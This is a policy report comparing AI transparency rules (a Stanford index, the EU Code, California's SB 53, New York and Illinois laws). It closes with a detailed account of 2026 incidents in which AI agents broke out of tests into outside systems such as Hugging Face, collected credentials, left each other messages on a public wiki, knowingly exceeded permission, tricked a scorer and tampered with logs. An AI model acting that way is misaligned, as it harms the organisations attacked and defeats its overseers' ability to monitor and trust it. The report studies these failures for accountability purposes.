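By a common rule of thumb, the computation used to train a model is about six times its number of parameters multiplied by its number of training tokens, so anyone who knows two of these figures can estimate the third. AI21 Labs' 2024 figures of 6 × 10²³ operations and 1.2 trillion tokens imply a model with about 83 billion parameters, if both describe the same training run. A company that wants to keep its model's size secret therefore also has to withhold either the computation or the token count.

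But not every company needs this secrecy, since IBM got all 34 upstream points. IBM may have less to hide, because it puts the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at only about $10 million. Developers disclose the least about computing power for the models that outsiders believe used the most of it. Companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for those that sell to both businesses and consumers. The researchers think business customers have more use for details about data and risks, which gives developers a reason to publish them.

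### What the AI Office can demand instead

The EU documentation form covers many of the facts that developers keep from the public. The table compares four of the index's indicators with the form.

| Indicator | Who disclosed it in 2025 | What the AI Office can get from the form |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer | The amount, to two significant figures |
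| Computation for the final training run | IBM and Writer | The amount, to two significant figures |
| Energy for the final training run | IBM and Writer | The amount, or "N/A" if a supplier withholds critical information |
| Amount of use | No company gave detailed statistics | The rules on acceptable use, but no usage figures |

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU Code's Transparency Chapter, yet none earned any of the first three points. For their newer models, the AI Office can now demand the three figures those points cover if it needs them for its work. The models in the 2025 edition were flagships in May of that year, so their developers have until August 2027 to document them for the EU.

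The index gives a zero when information isn't public, even if a regulator has it. OpenAI's score wouldn't change if it gave the AI Office every figure, because officials have to keep the figures confidential. Google's objection is much weaker for the form than for publication, since the AI Office doesn't build competing models, though the office would still need to protect the figures from leaks.

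The public sometimes knows more about how models are used than an official who has only the form. For example, Anthropic has published an analysis of a million consumer conversations with Claude. The AI Office could learn more from a Model Report or by asking for additional information.

Rishi Bommasani, who helps lead the index, was also one of the experts who wrote the EU's Code. He and his colleagues designed the index's new data indicators to match the EU template for training summaries, and expected the legal duty to publish these summaries to raise scores from 2026. The summaries that large developers have since published would probably earn them some points, for example where they name the public datasets they used.

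### How much a score tells the reader

The index's researchers don't inspect companies' records, so a developer that published a false energy figure in the right format would probably still get the point. Their best remedy is a set of indicators that award points for tests outsiders can repeat. However, only AI21 Labs and IBM published enough for others to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. This remedy also suits tests for bias better than tests for biological weapons, because publishing the prompts for weapons tests might help an attacker.

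A developer can earn a point with a true answer that tells readers little. Since 2025, it can get credit for stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the company that has it. This probably explains why Writer got full marks for usage data although no company published detailed statistics on the amount of use. The researchers adopted the rule partly because of conversations with companies, and it lets readers see who holds the missing information. But a reader who sees only the score would reasonably assume that Writer had published the figures.

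The total also gives every indicator the same weight, so publishing a log of changes to the model counts as much as publishing the results of its risk tests. Writer scored 72 overall and OpenAI 35, but OpenAI scored higher on risks (60% against 40%) and on the model's safeguards (80% against 40%). Those two categories are more useful than the total to someone worried about biological weapons. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) ask what information companies should publish, for whom, and what decisions it might inform. Within the index, only the detailed results can help with those questions.

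Companies can also prepare for the index. Almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of the examples the researchers sent out. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others 25. To see whether this gap reflected effort or openness, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on things a company must already have made public, such as a model's weights or its terms of use. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six points, and the others 3.5. The relative gap is much smaller, so willingness to fill in a long questionnaire probably accounts for a good part of the difference in total scores.

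The researchers wouldn't see all of this as cheating, because they want the index to encourage disclosure, even when a company publishes its energy use only to gain a point. They found that eight of the 13 companies now disclose how they protect their models from theft, and they credit the index with prompting some of these disclosures. They think companies can reveal this much with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not disclosing other information, both earned the point.

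The Stanford centre that houses the index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the researchers took a job at Google in October 2025. The paper discloses both facts and states that the partnerships didn't affect the scores and that the researcher left the project after the team had finalised the scores. The researchers publish the report behind each company's score, so readers can at least check whether IBM's disclosures justify its 95 points.

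## California's law: compulsory publication with a confidential channel

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new model. The Foundation Model Transparency Index can give a secretive company a low score but can't make it publish anything. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the act on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

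The legislators took the idea of publishing safety frameworks largely from the developers. The Act's findings, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), describe this as an established industry practice but add that not all developers report consistently or in enough detail. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and asked a group of experts for recommendations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the new bill much narrower, with a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

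### Who has to publish

The Act applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. This is ten times the figure at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later training counts too, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train exceeds the threshold if its developer uses another 2 × 10²⁵ on reinforcement learning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the Act's duties and all of its penalties apply only to large frontier developers.

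The invented developer of Alder, with its turnover of €2 billion, is easily large enough. But if it trained Alder with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report and would have no duties under California's law. Outsiders might not know whether the law covered Alder, because few developers publish how much computation they use. The legislators seem to have noticed this problem, since the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definitions, and must consider whether people outside a company can check who is covered.

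### What developers publish

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as foreseeable and material risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. The framework describes the developer's approach to subjects including:

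- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards that follow
- the review of risks and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- the use of outside evaluators
- the protection of unreleased models' parameters from theft
- the risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight

The Act doesn't set the thresholds or require particular safeguards. According to the committee's analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage the risks, so a developer that never uses outside evaluators could presumably comply by saying so.

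A large developer must review its framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. When xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks in 2025 without clear justification, critics could only complain. A large developer that did the same now would break the law, though the Act doesn't require the justification to be good.

The second publication is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified model, due by the day of deployment. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under the framework. Developers can meet the requirement by publishing this information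 in a system card.

The Act would have settled some of the arguments over late system cards in 2025. It counts a model as deployed once it is available to third parties, unless it was made available mainly for development or evaluation. So if its model was above the threshold, Google could not have excused a three-week delay just by calling a public release "experimental". The Act also has no exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer", so Birch, Alder's weaker successor, would need its own report if its training exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

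But the report only has to summarise the results, so the developer could probably reuse its brief EU summary of Alder's risks, which left out the virology score. A Californian reader would be better off than under the EU Code, because the summary would come out on release day without any argument about whether publication was necessary, but the reader might learn no more from it.

### Redactions and false statements

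A developer may redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with the law. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction, and keep the original text for five years.

A developer can avoid much of this by writing only a short summary. If the engineers' test report is 80 pages long and the published summary is two, the company hasn't redacted the other 78 and doesn't have to justify leaving them out. California also has no counterpart to the AI Office, which receives the full text from signatories. The attorney general can demand the original in an investigation, but before that, probably nobody in the state government compares it with the published version.

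The Act bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or how they manage those risks. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban isn't limited to the required documents, so it could apply to an interview or a blog post. It doesn't cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

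If Alder's developer published the same false virology score that it gave the AI Office, 8% instead of 35%, California's attorney general could sue over the statement itself, provided the difference was material to a catastrophic risk. The Commission would have to use indirect routes to impose a fine.

Breaches would still be hard to discover, so the Act bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who report a breach, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general or federal authorities. This protection covers only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, although others keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law. Legislators removed contractors from the Act's protection before the bill passed, whereas contractors can use the EU's whistleblower tool.

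### What only the state receives

Two kinds of document go to the California Office of Emergency Services, better known for coordinating the response to wildfires and earthquakes. The first is a report on any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four situations:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
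- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The developer must report the incident to the Office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents to the Office.

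An earlier version of the bill covered more incidents. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators responded to opposition partly by limiting some categories to incidents that cause harm. If thieves copied Alder's parameters and nobody had yet been hurt, the developer wouldn't have to report the theft in California, whereas the EU Code would require a report within five days. An escape from a test environment that injured nobody would have to be reported in California only if it fit the fourth category, which leaves room to argue about whether the model was deceiving its developer and how much the risk had increased.

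The second document is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models that the developer uses internally. Large developers send it to the Office every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and give to the Office in writing. This gives officials some warning about a model before its release, whereas an EU Model Report is normally due when the model goes on the market. The public gets neither the summary nor a transparency report for a model that stays inside the company. The bill originally required developers to publish these assessments, but legislators made them confidential.

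Both documents are exempt from the California Public Records Act, as are employees' reports. A journalist therefore has a weaker legal basis for requesting an incident report than for requesting a Model Report from the European Commission, which has to apply specific exceptions to withhold one. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to security and trade secrets.

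From January 2027, the Office must produce an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the governor and the legislature, and such reports are normally public. Readers could learn that developers reported four incidents, for example, but not which companies were involved. They also couldn't check whether a developer had failed to report an incident. The Act doesn't require a similar public report on the internal-use summaries.

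### The Californian documents beside the EU Code's

In the table, the Californian penalties apply to large developers, and "the Act" in the EU rows is the AI Act.

| Document | Who receives it | Redaction or secrecy | Deadline | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: safety framework | Published | Developer describes and justifies redactions | Changes within 30 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
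| EU Code: safety framework | Reported in full; summary published if necessary | Full text unredacted; summary may omit security details and commercial secrets | Five business days after confirmation; none for the summary | Fine only for breaching the Act |
| California: transparency report | Published | Developer describes and justifies redactions | By deployment | Up to $1 million per violation |
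| EU Code: Model Report | Reported in full; summary published if necessary | Full text omits only what national security laws require; summary as for the framework | By release, or up to 15 business days later; none for the summary | Fine only for breaching the Act |
| California: incident report | Reported | Exempt from public-records requests | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation |
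| EU Code: incident report | Reported | Confidential under the Act | 2 to 15 days | Fine for breaching the Act's own reporting duty |
| California: summary of internal-use risk | Reported | Exempt from public-records requests | Every three months, or the developer's own reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California: text behind redactions | Kept on file | Not public | Kept for five years | None specified |
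| EU Code: model documentation | On request | Confidential under the Act | Set by the AI Office; 14 days for customers | Fine for breaching the Act |

California has stricter rules on what developers must publish, and the EU has stricter rules on what they must give the regulator. A developer that operates in both places could send the AI Office the full Model Report and publish one system card that meets both sets of rules. The AI Office could then check the card Californians rely on against the report, but it couldn't tell them what the card left out.

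### Breaking a framework the company wrote

Under the voluntary pledges, a company that broke its own framework risked only embarrassment. SB 53 makes failure to comply with "its own frontier AI framework" a violation. If a company's conduct differs from the text of its framework, the attorney general can bring a civil action, and the court sets a penalty based on the severity of the violation. Nobody else can sue for the penalty, so a rival or campaign group that spots a breach has to persuade the attorney general to act.

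Publication already gives developers a reason to make vague promises, and the penalty strengthens that reason. If a developer promises tests by two outside laboratories and uses only one, it has broken the law. It probably wouldn't have broken the law if it had promised only to seek outside input "where appropriate".

The Act requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each subject, so the attorney general could argue that a very vague one doesn't comply. But without standards for an adequate approach, this argument would work only against frameworks with almost no content. The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because the Code lists in more detail what a framework must contain.

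The small penalty weakens the incentive somewhat. A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as large, and 0.005% for one with revenue of $20 billion. The original bill set the maximum at $10 million. The total could be higher if a court counted each model, or each missed test, as a separate violation. But for most developers, the publicity and the cost of the case would probably matter more than the fine. Companies also have commercial reasons to show customers that their promises are specific.

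Companies can also limit what they can be punished for by keeping voluntary commitments out of the framework the law requires. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. It can therefore make more ambitious promises in the voluntary policy with less legal risk. The separation may not fully protect the company, because SB 53 defines a framework broadly, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general could argue that the voluntary policy also fits this definition.

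### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first well-known allegation of a breach came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards promised in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune (2026) reported the argument:

1. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities.
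2. GPT-5.3-Codex reached the high level of cybersecurity risk.
3. OpenAI doesn't appear to have put those safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI disputed the first step. It said the model needed the extra safeguards only if high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report it released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rules before releasing the model.

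The outcome would depend on what the framework meant when OpenAI released the model. The Act excuses false statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, but has no such exception for breaking a framework. An honest misreading by OpenAI's staff would therefore not be a complete defence, though it might reduce the penalty. OpenAI's stronger argument is that it wrote the text and knows what it intended. But readers can rely only on the published words, and a company that may explain them afterwards could make a firm commitment conditional whenever it became inconvenient.

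Another, smaller question is whether the safety report only explained the framework or materially changed it. If it made a material change, OpenAI had 30 days to publish a new version and justify the change; otherwise, the company had nothing more to do. Vague wording makes it hard to tell which happened, so the attorney general has a reason to care about it even when no disaster has followed.

Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies choose their own safety plan and change it as needed. The attorney general's office replied that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but it doesn't seem to have brought a case over the model. The complaint still shows that outsiders can use these documents, since the Midas Project could compare a public framework with a public safety report.

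### The attorney general's case against OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September. On 30 September he served a subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) also mentions monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Bonta said his team was looking "very closely" at Anthropic as well as OpenAI.

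On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. The first is that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, partly by making misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing. The second is that unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning one that affected a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is brought directly under SB 53, although the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices and could in principle be used against conduct that breaches another statute.

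The older law has some advantages for the state. SB 53 provides only for a civil penalty and limits the relevant statements to those about catastrophic risk, a standard that is hard to meet for an attack that killed nobody. Under his two claims, Bonta can ask the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money and give up profits. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) gives the penalty sought as $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. One maximum penalty under SB 53 equals 400 of these, but a court may find many violations in a single course of conduct.

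The suit is partly about disclosure. According to the complaint, as Xinhua reports it, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27. Investigators therefore obtained a figure that voluntary publication had not provided, but they apparently didn't get much detail. Bonta's office told the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI hadn't answered its "detailed questions" (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The complaint dismisses what the company did provide as mostly public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages, according to a CyberScoop passage quoted in The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

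OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports. He added that the suit singles out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court had ruled on the allegations when the suit was reported, and the figures come from California's complaint. The 80 incidents may not all have been attacks on other organisations.

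Other states are also asking for more. After the attack, Pennsylvania joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A company under investigation has an interest in appearing cooperative, but stricter rules would also bind its competitors.

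### New York, Illinois and the federal government

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows a similar pattern and applies from January 2027. Large developers must publish information about their safety protocols, but must report individual incidents to the state. They have 72 hours to do so after determining that an incident has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the developers and publish annual reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

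Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent audits. California's bill originally included audits from 2030, but legislators dropped them. An auditor could check whether Alder's developer ran the tests in its framework, which neither a summary nor a redacted report can prove. The public would benefit directly only if it could read the findings, though even a confidential audit might make a developer more careful about what it publishes.

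Donald Trump signed an executive order in 2025 that aimed to block state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself. Congress would have to override the statute, or a court would have to strike it down. Bonta's office says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent state regulation, but in September 2026 he and attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to regulate large developers.

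SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. It also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with federal incident-reporting rules in place of compliance with the state's own, provided the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. Those rules don't have to require reporting to the state, so a developer could send its incident reports to a federal agency and California might never see them.

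## The AI agent incidents of 2026: who was told, and when

In 2026, AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on their own) from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached other organisations' computer systems without permission. All three companies had signed the EU Code, under which a serious cybersecurity breach calls for a report to the AI Office within five days. The main cases are these:

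- **Hugging Face:** In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test.
- **Medicare:** On 18 June, OpenAI's agents reached the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.
- **Anthropic's tests:** In cybersecurity tests dating back to April, Anthropic's models hacked into the systems of three organisations.
- **Google's test:** In a test in May, Google's agents reached outside systems.
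- **DseWiki:** From May to July, thousands of OpenAI's agents used this German site for software developers as a message board.
- **RubyGems:** In May, OpenAI's agents used this public registry of software packages, which outside researchers describe as an attempted attack and OpenAI describes as harmless.

The list is incomplete. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar escape in the summer, and California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 incidents at OpenAI alone.

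| Incident | Date in 2026 | Developer knew | Developer told the victim | An authority learned | The public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | Law enforcement by 16 July, from Hugging Face; European Commission by 21 July, from OpenAI | Of the attack on 16 July, from Hugging Face; of OpenAI's role on 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Medicare | 18 June | August | 10 September | Australian government on 10 September, from OpenAI | Unclear |
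| Anthropic's tests | From April | Unclear | Unclear | European Commission before the public, from Anthropic | 30 July, from Anthropic |
| Google's test | May | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | September, from a press report that Google then confirmed |
| DseWiki | 11 May–2 July | Weeks before 5 September | Unclear | Reports conflict | Late August, from outside researchers |
| RubyGems | May | Unclear | Unclear | AI Office knew by 18 September but had no formal report | 11 September, from outside researchers |

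In four of the six cases, the public first heard about the incident from somebody other than the developer. In the first case, the victim, Hugging Face, told users on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked the company, but didn't yet know whose agent it was (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

OpenAI didn't know at first that it was responsible for the attack either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. Three days later, after an internal alert, it contacted Hugging Face again about some credentials that OpenAI's agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI found out it was responsible.

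### How long disclosure took

The ranges in the next table allow for uncertainty about exact dates and for incidents that lasted several days.

| Incident | From the developer's knowledge to its first known notice to an authority | From the event to the first public account |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | At most 1 day | 3–5 days; 8–10 days for OpenAI's role |
| Medicare | 10–40 days | Unclear |
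| Anthropic's tests | Unclear | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Google's test | Unclear | 93–152 days |
| DseWiki | Unclear | About 8–15 weeks |
| RubyGems | No formal report to the AI Office by 18 September | 103–133 days |

Only the middle column can be compared with the Code's five-day deadline, because both count from when the developer learned of the incident. OpenAI took at least 44 days to learn of the Medicare incident, and those days wouldn't count toward the deadline. The Code sets no deadline for telling the public.

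### Whether the five-day deadline applied

The attack on Hugging Face is the incident most likely to count as a serious cybersecurity breach, because the agents took control of production servers and copied private data. Counting from 20 July, OpenAI's initial report was due by 25 July. Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed them before the companies' incidents became public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express. If so, OpenAI informed them on 20 or 21 July. The company seems to have been quick, though a private briefing isn't necessarily the report that the Code describes.

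The reporting period could arguably have started earlier. OpenAI's technical report on the incident shows that on 5 July staff found an administrator-level compromise of a server in the company's research network, which its agents had caused. If this was already a serious breach, and staff understood the agents' part in it, the incident report was due on 10 July, the day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But the damage was still confined to OpenAI, and the company maintains that the leaders handling the problem didn't know about the agents' message board. A report on 10 July probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

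The Act's exemption for models still in development might cover the research model that caused most of the damage. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, also took part, and one of its agents ran code on a Hugging Face server. OpenAI could argue that the tested version lacked the commercial version's safeguards, but that might not reassure a regulator.

The Medicare case looks worse for OpenAI. Even if the company learned of the incident on 31 August, it took twice as long as the Code allows to tell the Australian government. The Code's limit applied only if the incident was a serious breach, which it surely was if the agents obtained patients' records, but probably wasn't if they got no further than a login page. Telling the Australian government also doesn't meet a duty to report to the AI Office, and it is unclear whether OpenAI told the Office.

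Anthropic's models got into three organisations' systems, which seems to be the kind of breach the five-day reporting deadline covers. At least three months passed between the earliest test and publication, but this doesn't prove that Anthropic reported late, since it may not have noticed the problem until July. Its notice to the Commission was on time only if it came within five days of that discovery, and both dates are unclear. It is also unclear what the agents in Google's test reached and whether Google told the AI Office.

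DseWiki is a harder case because nobody has shown that the agents stole anything or did measurable harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline. The researchers who discovered the activity counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, some of which tried to exploit the site's security flaws, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). A failed attempt is probably a near miss, which signatories don't have to report as an incident.

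Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the DseWiki incident anyway. The Next Web and ABC Color wrote on 7 September that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, lists DseWiki among the incidents that OpenAI had not reported. In the quoted remarks, the Commission's spokesman confirmed "an incident report" from OpenAI without specifying the incident. He refused to give the report's date, so he may have meant the one on Hugging Face. If the Commission published the date and subject of each report it receives, readers could settle this without learning anything that would help an attacker.

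A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. OpenAI says it couldn't confirm that its agents had tried to exploit security flaws there. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly. The law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be, so a narrow reading may be correct, even though it is convenient for developers.

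### What California's office heard

Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow of the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53 for a compulsory report. It is unclear whether OpenAI told the office about the attack informally. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that the company said it was working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world, which may include this one. It is also unclear whether the developers told any state office about the other incidents.

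Arnold and Llerena had reached a similar but more cautious conclusion in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). Only the category for a model that deceives its developer could apply, because the other three require injury or mass damage. The agents had got around OpenAI's controls, but no public information showed whether they had tried to hide it. The exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably didn't apply, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and hadn't planned an attack on a real company. The increase in catastrophic risk was the hardest condition to meet, since nobody was hurt and the financial damage was limited.

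Their main objection is that officials can't tell whether an incident meets these conditions without the information a report would give them. Even a compulsory report could have been very short, because the law requires little more than the date and a brief summary. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws wouldn't have helped much.

### What the August reports made public

In its first statement, published on 21 July and updated a week later, OpenAI (2026) said that its models had escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. It credited its own security team with discovering the activity internally. This was accurate, but a reader could easily have concluded that OpenAI had caught the problem early.

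Much more came out on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published 91 pages of their own (Fortune, 2026). The most important news, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised, was that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June, an alert led staff to a running cybersecurity test, and the staff on duty advised that there was no need to stop it.

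OpenAI's documents also contain information that other developers can use:

- OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack, which suggests that developers should look for impossible tasks in their own tests.
- Some agents recognised that they were exceeding their permission. One described attacking Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).
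- OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

A confidential report to the AI Office could have included all of this, but Hugging Face's users would not have learned that OpenAI had warnings, and other developers could not have checked their tests for the same faults. OpenAI may also have had a stronger reason to be thorough because outsiders were publishing an account on the same day.

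The outside investigation also added evidence that had been missing from the debate over California's law. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, wrote METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents tried to trick the test's scorer into accepting cheated answers and tried to tamper with logs. This makes the case that the agents were deceptive stronger than it looked in July, though it doesn't establish a catastrophic risk. These findings came out 16 days after Snow told legislators that the incident fell below the threshold.

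The investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI defined the period of the incident as 7 to 13 July. The copy on Redwood Research's website gives a longer scope, starting on 26 June, but still leaves out the warnings in May, the RubyGems incident and the Medicare incident. Critics objected that OpenAI had imposed restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.

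OpenAI could also redact the investigators' report. The investigators stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Readers still have to trust the investigators, but that is better than having to trust the company. OpenAI's own report also omits the name of one affected platform, which it calls "Organization 1".

METR has since called for more thorough independent investigations. According to The Decoder, these would examine whether agents deceived people or colluded, which parts of their training caused the behaviour, and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR acknowledges that they could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower first investigation could give the public the basic facts sooner.

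### What the companies promised next

When OpenAI confirmed the DseWiki incident on 5 September, it called for industry standards on reporting such events and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. It published the framework on 16 September, along with further cases of misbehaviour by its models. Euractiv describes it as an internal framework for faster reporting. Faster reporting would help with delays like the one over Medicare, but OpenAI still decides which incidents to disclose.

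Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more ambitious promise in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He committed the company to hosting embedded outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

Such evaluators might notice an incident that the developer has misunderstood. An evaluator working at OpenAI on 27 June, when staff decided to let the test continue, could have asked why agents in separate tests were exchanging messages, and perhaps persuaded someone to stop them two weeks before the attack. If OpenAI had ignored her, her next step would have depended on whether her contract let her warn the AI Office, Hugging Face or the public.

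It is unclear whether the evaluators at either company may publish what they find. The METR and Redwood investigation is an encouraging precedent, but OpenAI agreed to it after the attack was public, and it covered a single incident. An evaluator with continuous access would also see problems that nobody outside the company knows about, and the company has more reason to keep those quiet. In November, the AI Office was still consulting on evaluators' publication rights.
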